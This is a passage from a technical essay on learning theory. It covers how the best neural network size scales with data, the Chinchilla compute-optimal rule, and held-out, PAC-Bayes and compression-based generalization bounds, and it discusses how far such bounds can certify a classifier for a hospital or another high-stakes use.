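Hestness and colleagues also recorded how the best network size grew with the sample size n, so the theory can be tested without knowing β or d*. Suppose the best network has about n^w weights and its class size V is proportional to that number, up to logarithms. The estimation error in the cross-entropy is then about n^(w-1). At the best size, this error matches the excess cross-entropy, n^(-a), so w should equal 1 - a.

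| Task | Exponent a of the cross-entropy | Predicted w | Measured w |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Next character | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.78 and 0.92 |
| Next word | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.69 to 0.78 |

The agreement is rough, but in every case the best network grows more slowly than the sample, as the theory requires. Subtracting a floor from the learning curves would raise the exponent a and lower the predictions. For instance, Chinchilla's exponent of 0.28 would give a prediction of 0.72 for text, although that exponent was measured on different text and much larger networks.

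Bahri and colleagues varied the width and depth of residual networks on CIFAR-10. Widening the networks steepened the learning curve up to a certain width, beyond which more width neither helped nor hurt. Changing the depth from 10 to 40 layers had a mild effect. These results fit the earlier bounds for networks that are too small.

### A fixed sample or a fixed compute budget

Developers of language models usually size them by a different rule. *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) recounts that Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 transformers with up to 16 billion weights and found that the number of weights and the number of training tokens should grow at about the same rate. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting rule of thumb as 20 tokens per weight. Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla model has 70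 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

The rule comes from fitting the loss with

E + A/S^a + B/n^b,

where E is the floor, S the number of weights and n the number of tokens. Training takes about 6·S·n arithmetic operations, so on a fixed compute budget a larger network must see fewer tokens. Minimising the formula under this constraint makes S grow like n^(b/a). *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) points out that the ratio of tokens to weights stays nearly constant because a and b are nearly equal. With the fitted values of 0.34 and 0.28, S grows like n^0.82.

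The convergence theorems instead concern the network with the lowest error for a fixed sample, however much computation it needs. The two recommendations are for different problems, so they do not directly contradict each other. The fitted formula cannot be used to find the network with the lowest error, because the loss it predicts at fixed n keeps falling as S grows.

The constraint explains only part of the difference. A classical bound for the cross-entropy has the form S^(-p) + S/n, where the estimation error, S/n, grows with the network size S. Minimising this bound gives S = n^(1/(1+p)) for a fixed sample size, and the same power of n for a fixed compute budget. For p = 0.34 this is n^0.75, which is fairly close to n^0.82. The two approaches differ mainly in whether estimation error increases with network size.

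According to *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), DeepMind never released the raw measurements behind the original fit, so refits rely on 245 runs that Besiroglu and colleagues transcribed from the published figures. Barkeshli and colleagues find that the formula often fits worse than a small neural network trained to predict the loss. They also have preliminary evidence that, under a different scaling of weights and learning rates, the best ratio of tokens to weights is not constant. Twenty tokens per weight is best only if the training budget is all that matters. Developers often train a smaller model on far more tokens because it takes less compute to run afterwards.

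In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) directly tested how large a language model should be for a fixed amount of data, which is the question the theorems address. They trained networks with 150 million to 1.4 billion weights on a sample of 200 million tokens, with no limit on the number of passes. With the usual settings, the network with 1.4 billion weights did worse than the one with 600 million, so there was a finite best size, as the classical bounds suggest.

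With weight decay of up to about 30 times the usual strength, every larger network did better. The loss followed

3.43 + 0.05/S^1.02, with S in billions of weights.

This formula fits three constants to only four network sizes, but repeating the experiment with three random seeds moved the limit by at most 0.02. The best size at a fixed sample therefore depends on how strongly training constrains the weights, which agrees with the theorems that limit the length of the weight vector instead of the number of weights. At 1.4 billion weights the loss is within about 0.04 of its limit, so a larger single network would barely reduce it. Averaging many networks of 300 million weights each, trained on the same 200 million tokens, lowered the estimated limit to 3.27.

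## Can these results show that a trained classifier is trustworthy?

A hospital that wants to use an image classifier needs to know how often that classifier will be wrong on the hospital's own patients. Three kinds of guarantee could help. A convergence rate describes how fast a method's error falls over a whole class of distributions. A training-data bound is calculated for one trained network from the examples used to train it. A held-out bound is also calculated for one network, but from examples that were not used in training. Held-out bounds need the fewest assumptions and usually give the tightest guarantee.

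### A bound from fresh examples

Suppose we test a finished network on m fresh labelled examples. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the measured error is far from the true error:

P(|measured error - true error| > t) ≤ 2·exp(-2mt²).

For m = 10,000, the right-hand side equals 0.05 when t is 0.0136. If the network gets 3% of the test examples wrong, its true error is therefore between 1.6% and 4.4%, with 95% confidence. This interval does not depend on the network's depth, width, number of inputs or training method. It is valid only if the test examples are independent draws from the distribution the network will face in use, and the network does not change in response to them.

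Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose limit when errors are rare, because it allows for the larger random variation of an error rate near 50%. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) uses a sharper method that Langford proposed in 2005. It finds the largest true error rate that would still give at least a 5% chance of so few mistakes. For 100 mistakes in 10,000 examples, the upper limit is about 1.2%, compared with 2.2% from the one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality. With no mistakes, it is 0.03%.

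Using the same test set to choose a network weakens the guarantee, but only slowly as the number of networks tested grows. If we test 1,000 networks and keep the best, the margin of error grows from 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points. This assumes that all 1,000 networks existed before the test. A developer who designs each new network after seeing the previous score can overfit the test set much faster.

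### Why a rate cannot give this number

A rate of n^(-1/4) with an unknown constant is compatible with any error at n = 10,000. Even with a known constant, the theorem would bound only the average excess risk over all possible training samples. If that average is 0.01, Markov's inequality guarantees only that the excess risk of one trained network is at most 0.2 with 95% confidence. To bound the network's total error, the hospital would also have to add the error of the Bayes classifier, which it doesn't know.

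The theorem also applies only if the distribution belongs to the stated class and training finds the network that the theorem describes. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their separation condition, like the standard noise condition, is "hard to verify for real data". They defend rates by arguing that generalisation bounds without minimax optimality may offer little practical guidance. That argument is reasonable for choosing a method, but it doesn't help the hospital certify the network it already has.

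### Margin bounds

Training-data bounds are meant to avoid the need for fresh labels. But a large network can fit its training examples perfectly and still misclassify new ones, so the bound must add a penalty for the network's flexibility.

A margin bound makes the penalty smaller when the network classifies its training examples decisively. For the linear model from the discussion of gradient descent, with weights of length at most R and features of length at most 1, the standard form is

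true error ≤ share of training examples with y·f(x) ≤ ν + 2R/(ν√n) + (log(1/δ)/(2n))^(1/2).

Here ν is a margin chosen in advance, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 - δ. If R = 10, ν = 1 and every training example is classified correctly by more than that margin, the middle term is 0.2 for 10,000 examples and 0.02 for a million.

For deep networks, the usual versions replace R with a quantity that grows like the product of the layers' weight norms. If each of 18 layers can stretch its input tenfold, the product is 10^18. Bazinet and colleagues calculated a recent norm-based bound for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. The network misclassified 5.8% of the test images, while the upper bound on its error was 3.8·10^21 percent. Such a bound is called vacuous because it guarantees nothing better than guessing.

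### PAC-Bayes bounds

A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a random network whose weights come from a distribution Q. Before seeing the data, we choose a reference distribution P, called the prior. Training may then choose any Q, but the bound charges for the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two:

average true error ≤ average training error + ((KL(Q,P) + log(n/δ)) / (2(n-1)))^(1/2).

If many nearby networks fit the data almost equally well, Q can spread over all of them. It then overlaps more with P, which reduces the penalty. The bound is therefore lower for solutions in a broad, flat region of weight space.

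In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) used this idea to get the first informative bounds for networks with far more weights than training examples. They trained networks on 55,000 MNIST images to separate the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. They then adjusted Q by gradient descent to make the bound as small as possible, with P centred on the network's random starting weights.

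| Network with 600 hidden units | True labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Training error of the original network | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Test error of the original network | 1.8% | 50.8% |
| Training error of the random network | 2.8% | 11.2% |
| KL(Q,P) | 5,144 | 201,131 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 16.1% | vacuous |

The simple formula above gives a bound of about 24% for the true labels. Dziugaite and Roy obtained 16.1% from a sharper version that takes advantage of the low training error. Their bounds for all networks trained on true labels were between 16% and 22%.

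The last column shows that the bound distinguishes true labels from random ones. A bound based only on the network's size could not do this, because the same architecture can fit both. But the PAC-Bayes bound gives a much weaker guarantee than a test on held-out data. A test on 10,000 held-out images bounds the original network's error at about 2.3%, whereas the PAC-Bayes bound uses 55,000 images and applies to the random network instead of the original one.

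### Bounds for large language models

For a language model, the most successful approach has been to compress it. If a description of C bits is enough to reconstruct the network, there are at most 2^C such networks, and we can apply Hoeffding's inequality to all of them at once. The result is roughly

true error ≤ training error + ((C·log 2 + 2·log C + log(1/δ)) / (2n))^(1/2).

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi and Finzi) gave the first informative bounds for pretrained language models, with up to 849 million weights. The networks needed such extreme compression that the ones with the best bounds produced ungrammatical text, according to *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024).

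Lotfi and colleagues obtained bounds for larger models by counting tokens instead of documents, since a collection contains far more tokens. Using 1.2 trillion tokens and versions of LLaMA2 with about two bits per weight, they bounded how often a model's top guess for the next token is wrong.

| Model | Bound on the error | Penalty at exactly two bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2, 7 billion weights | 47.5% | 6 percentage points |
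| LLaMA2, 70 billion weights | 58.3% | 20 percentage points |
| Random guessing | 99.99% | |

The last column follows from the formula and shows why the larger model has the worse guarantee. The larger model fits the text better, but its longer description weakens the guarantee more than the better fit strengthens it.

The guarantee is also limited to the average error on contexts in the sampled text and does not cover new ones. Tokens in a document are not independent, so the proof holds those contexts fixed and redraws only the next token. Lotfi and colleagues reply that the next token is often very uncertain, so memorising the text would not be enough to keep this error low. They also found that an estimate of the bounded quantity had a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks across GPT-2 models. This is encouraging, but GPT-2 comes in only a few sizes, and almost any measure that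 improves with size would correlate strongly with accuracy.

Generalization bounds need not be looser for larger models if the training data grows too. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) studies models whose training data grows in proportion to their number of weights, as the Chinchilla rule recommends. Its bounds use an inequality that accounts for the variance of the loss, and they tighten as the models grow.

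*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports upper bounds on loss of 14.8 bits per token for GPT-2 Small and 13.6 for Gemma-2B. These bounds are technically informative because they are lower than the loss from guessing (15.6 and 18.0 bits), but they are about twice the measured losses (7.4 and 6.4 bits). With a smaller calibration set of 32,000, the GPT-2 bound becomes vacuous.

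The tightest recent results are for fine-tuning. Zhu, Alur and Kang (*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, 2026) trained a model with 4 billion weights on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, such as mathematics problems and programs with unit tests. They first trained a flexible "teacher", then taught a "student" version to imitate it through a very small change to the original weights. Only this change counts toward the description length, because the original model was already fixed. For three of the four types of task, the reported penalty is 7 to 8 points at about half a million examples, which corresponds to a change of roughly one kilobyte.

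The accuracy guaranteed with 95% confidence was 6 to 11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's. This is a major improvement on earlier bounds, but the guarantee holds only if the original model does not depend on the examples used in the bound, which is hard to check. The general-knowledge tasks include questions from public datasets such as MMLU and ARC, which are older than the model and could have been in its pretraining data. If they were, the formula would not account for what the model had already memorised.

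### When a training-data bound is worth having

Zhu and colleagues could have set aside 10,000 examples and certified the accuracy to within 1.4 points. The same comparison is possible for the CIFAR-10 network that Bazinet and colleagues studied. Their method trains a simpler network that has a good bound of its own, then uses unlabelled images to measure how often the two networks disagree:

error of the original ≤ error of the simpler network + rate of disagreement.

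The table gives upper limits on the original network's error, all with 99% confidence.

| Basis of the bound | Limit on the error |
|---|---|
| Size of the weights | 3.8·10^21 percent |
| Partition of the input space | 91% |
| Compressed simpler network | 35% |
| Random simpler network with a PAC-Bayes bound | 28% |
| Simpler network trained on a random subset | 17% |
| Labels for the 9,000 images used to measure disagreement | about 6.5% |

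The last row is a direct calculation from the network's 5.8% test error. The disagreement method's best result, 17%, also relies on held-out data, because the method tests the simpler network on the training images left out of the random subset.

Measuring disagreement is more useful when a company replaces one network with another. In tests on Amazon reviews, Bazinet and colleagues showed that some versions of language models with four bits per weight disagree with the originals on at most about 2% of inputs. Without any labeled data, this implies that the new model's error is at most about two percentage points higher than the original's.

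Bounds computed from training data can also have scientific value, because a tight bound can identify a property that makes a network generalise, while a test measures only how well it does so. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) make this distinction in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, where they call a validation set "a post hoc measurement". They also prove that many proposed explanations cannot succeed in general.

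### Can training-data bounds be tight?

*Generalization bounds for deep learning*, a 2020 survey, sorts bounds by what their penalty depends on, and calls those whose penalty is the same for every network in a class uniform convergence bounds. These bounds guarantee that no network in the class has a large gap between its training error and its true error. Nagarajan and Kolter argued in 2019 that such bounds can fail even after we remove from the class every network that training would not realistically produce. Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), develops the argument.

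The high-dimensional example from the discussion of benign overfitting shows how this can happen. Its classifier multiplies each of the 1,000 training inputs by its label and adds up the results. When no labels are flipped, it misclassifies only about 0.13% of new inputs.

Reversing the noise in every training input, while keeping its class centre, μ or -μ, gives a mirrored sample that was exactly as likely as the original, because the noise is symmetric. The classifier's score for each mirrored input contains about +100,000 from the centres and about -1,000,000 from the reversed noise, so the classifier gets all 1,000 inputs wrong. A uniform bound must hold for typical samples, including the mirrored one, and for every classifier that training typically produces, including this one. It must therefore allow a gap of nearly 100 percentage points, even though the classifier is excellent.

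*Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) describes two replies. Negrea and colleagues apply uniform convergence to a surrogate that behaves like the trained classifier but has not memorised the noise. Bartlett and colleagues recover uniform convergence in a restricted setting. In the example, a classifier based on μ alone would be a suitable surrogate, since reversing the noise barely affects its accuracy. But we would still have to prove that the trained classifier is nearly as accurate as the surrogate, which requires information about the distribution or extra data.

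Gastpar and colleagues consider any formula that estimates a network's true error using only the training set, the chosen network and the class it came from. They prove that if the sample size is at most half the class's VC-dimension, the estimate is wrong by about 1/8 or more for a large share of the possible combinations of training method and distribution.

A simplified case shows why. Suppose there are 20,000 equally likely inputs, and the class contains every possible labelling of them. A sample of 10,000 draws misses about 61% of the inputs. The chosen network could label all the missed inputs correctly, or the true labels there could have been set by coin tosses, giving an error of about 30%. The training set can be the same in both cases, so any single estimate of the error from it is off by about 15 points in at least one of them.

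Even when the training method is known, a bound on the classifier's error may not be tight for every distribution. Gastpar and colleagues show this with parity functions, whose label depends on whether an odd number of selected input bits equal 1. Two different parity functions disagree on half of all inputs. If several of them fit the sample, the chosen one has an error of either 0 or 1/2, so any estimate is wrong by at least 1/4 in one of these cases. A method that learns a suitable set of parity functions well therefore cannot have a bound that is tight for every distribution. Bounds for a particular method and distribution can still be tight, and Gastpar and colleagues recommend looking for those. They also accept that other researchers may reasonably interpret their theorems differently.

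These theorems do not invalidate the bounds of Dziugaite and Roy or Zhu and colleagues. A certificate must always be valid, but it needs to be tight only for the network it certifies. The bound for random labels was too loose to be useful, but this did not affect the bound for true labels. The objections are more damaging to the claim that one formula explains why neural networks generalise. According to *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, Jiang and colleagues found that many of the quantities in these bounds are negatively correlated with generalisation, so they would rank networks in the wrong order.

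### Rare groups

An average error can hide a serious problem in a small group. Suppose 98% of patients belong to group A and 2% to group B, and the classifier errs on 1% of group A and 40% of group B. Its overall error is

0.98 · 0.01 + 0.02 · 0.40 = 0.018, or 1.8%.

A test on 10,000 random patients would show that the overall error is below about 3.2%. Only about 200 of those patients would be from group B. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to both groups at once, puts the error between 30% and 50% for group B and below 2.5% for group A. The test therefore reveals the problem only if someone calculates the error separately for each group.

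A convergence rate can also cover a small group if the input shows who belongs to it. Excess risk is never negative at any input, so a group that makes up a fraction p of the population satisfies

excess risk in the group ≤ (overall excess risk)/p.

The guarantee for group B is 50 times weaker than for the whole population. At a rate of n^(-1/4), making up that factor takes 50^4, or 6.25 million, times as much data. In theory, training a separate classifier on group B needs far less data, because a sample about 50 times as large would include as many group B patients as the original sample had in total. The constants may be worse, though, if the groups have much in common that a shared network could have learned.

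Even the Bayes classifier can make many errors on one group if the input does not show group membership. Suppose the same scan usually means disease in group B but not in group A, and group A is large enough that most people with that scan are healthy. The Bayes classifier then predicts no disease for everyone with that scan, which is wrong for most of those in group B. Its excess risk is zero, and no amount of data will fix these errors.

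### Changed inputs

A classifier trained at one hospital may be used at another with a different mix of patients. If η stays the same and no type of patient becomes more than W times as common, the excess risk grows by at most a factor of W. If every patient at the new hospital belongs to group B, then W = 50 and the bound is the same as the earlier inequality for rare groups.

The factor W can be infinite when the new hospital has patients in a part of the input space where training examples were extremely scarce. Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, describe this scarcity with an exponent, here called g. Around each new input, a ball of small radius r must have an old probability of at least a constant times r^g times its new probability. For η with smoothness β up to 1 and new inputs that are spread regularly, a nearest-neighbour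 classifier then achieves the rate

n^(-β(q+1)/(2β+d+g)).

The reason is again the small-cube argument. A cube of side h now contains about n·h^(d+g) training examples instead of n·h^d, so the shift acts like g extra input dimensions. For d = 10, β = 1 and q = 1, halving the excess risk takes 64 times as much data without a shift and 256 times as much with g = 4.

Both results assume that η does not change. If a new scanner or treatment changes the probability of a label for the same image, old labels can be misleading, and no test on unlabelled images can rule out such a change. Zhu and colleagues state that their main bound fails when the distribution shifts. They offer a version for a new distribution, but it requires labelled examples from that distribution. Its margin of error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of those examples. This version is a held-out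 bound, so it does not depend on compressing the network.

### Deliberately altered inputs

Excess risk is barely affected by mistakes in regions that have almost no probability, but an attacker can look for those regions. In the networks with thin spikes from the discussion of over-parametrisation, an attacker who can move an input slightly could push it into a nearby spike, even though random inputs almost never land in one.

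A guarantee against this requires an accurate estimate of η at every input, not just on average. Suppose the estimate is always within e of η, and η has smoothness β up to 1 with constant M. If the attacker can move an input by at most ρ, the altered input gets a different label from the one the Bayes classifier gives the original only where |2η - 1| is at most 2(e + M·ρ^β). The noise condition then gives

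excess risk under attack ≤ C·(2e + 2M·ρ^β)^(q+1).

Local averaging can reduce e at a rate of (log n / n)^(β/(2β+d)) when inputs are evenly spread. More data does not reduce the term with ρ. For β = q = M = C = 1 and ρ = 0.05, the bound never falls below 0.01. In the earlier example with η(x) = x, an attacker of this strength can add 0.005 to the error of even the Bayes classifier, so some increase in error is unavoidable.

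High dimension makes the problem worse. Changing each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image by 0.01 moves the image a distance of 0.55. A person might not notice the change, but with the same constants, the bound exceeds 1 and so guarantees nothing.

### The reliability of stated probabilities

A doctor may want to know whether predictions labeled "90% likely" are right 90% of the time. Low excess classification risk doesn't guarantee this, because it depends only on which side of 1/2 each predicted probability falls. A network could match the Bayes classifier while assigning probability 0.999 to every class it predicts and being right only 90% of the time. Training with logistic loss aims to estimate the true probabilities, but its guarantees are rates with unknown constants.

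Held-out data can provide a numerical guarantee. One way is to divide the predicted probabilities into ten ranges chosen in advance and replace each prediction with the label's observed frequency in its range. With 1,000 held-out examples in each range, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 95% confidence that all ten frequencies are within 5.5 percentage points of the true ones, without any assumption about η or the network.

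This loses detail because the classifier can now give only ten different probabilities, each an average over the patients in that range. A range labelled 70% could contain some patients with a risk of 50% and others with a risk of 90%. Using 100 ranges would separate patients more finely, but each range would have only 100 examples, and the margin of error would grow to about 20 points.

### From generalisation to trust

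Zhu and colleagues make the most direct case for using generalisation bounds as assurance. They propose "verified specialization", in which a developer trains a model for one domain and obtains a guaranteed minimum accuracy before deploying it. They consider this especially relevant to high-stakes uses. Similarly, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2021 guidance on machine learning includes an objective for applicants to provide quantifiable guarantees of generalisation.

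Understanding why a network generalises can also help engineers judge when to trust it. If it generalises because η is simple or the classes are far apart, engineers can predict that it will do worse where those conditions fail, which they couldn't do from a test score alone. Hu and colleagues suggest that their results help explain how networks exploit well-separated classes and low-dimensional structure.

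The argument against is that the theorems' conditions cannot be checked and may stop holding after deployment, and researchers who prove such bounds often agree. Zhu and colleagues exclude tools and environments that change between training and use, and their experiments stop at 4 billion weights, while many deployed models are far larger. Their guarantee also covers only the automatic score, so a program that passes the unit tests can still contain a bug or security flaw that the tests do not cover.

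Very low failure rates are also hard to demonstrate. To show with 95% confidence that a classifier errs less than once in a million cases, a developer needs about 3 million independent test cases with no errors. Aviation often aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and showing this with the same confidence would take about 3 billion hours of failure-free testing. Bounds computed from training data cannot establish such low rates either, because the penalty they add to the training error is usually several percentage points.

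The sceptics are right about convergence rates, because we don't know whether the assumptions hold for real data or what the constants are, but they are only partly right about held-out bounds. A held-out bound is sound evidence that the error on a specific population, measured in a specific way, was below a certain level at the time of the test. A safety case can use that evidence, but it also needs separate evidence that the population has not changed and that the measure captures the harm that matters.

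### What a user can check

Most of the useful checks need labelled cases from the place where the classifier will be used, and none requires access to its weights. The 95% confidence level in the table applies to each row separately.

| What to check | Data | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Overall error | 10,000 fresh labelled cases | within 1.4 points |
| Error in each of five groups | 2,000 labelled cases per group | all within 3.6 points |
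| Stated probabilities, in ten ranges | 1,000 labelled cases per range | all within 5.5 points |
| A replacement that disagrees with the old model on 1% of cases | 10,000 unlabelled cases | error at most 1.2 points higher |
| Change since deployment | 500 newly labelled cases each month | within 6.1 points each month |

The user should choose the groups and ranges before looking at the results, and keep the test cases away from whoever trains the model. If the test data is public, the user may also want to ask whether it could have been in the model's pretraining data.

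The margin of error depends on how many independent cases the test contains. If 10,000 images come from 100 patients, and the classifier tends to be right or wrong on all of a patient's images together, the test contains closer to 100 independent cases than 10,000. The margin of error is then about 14 percentage points instead of 1.4.
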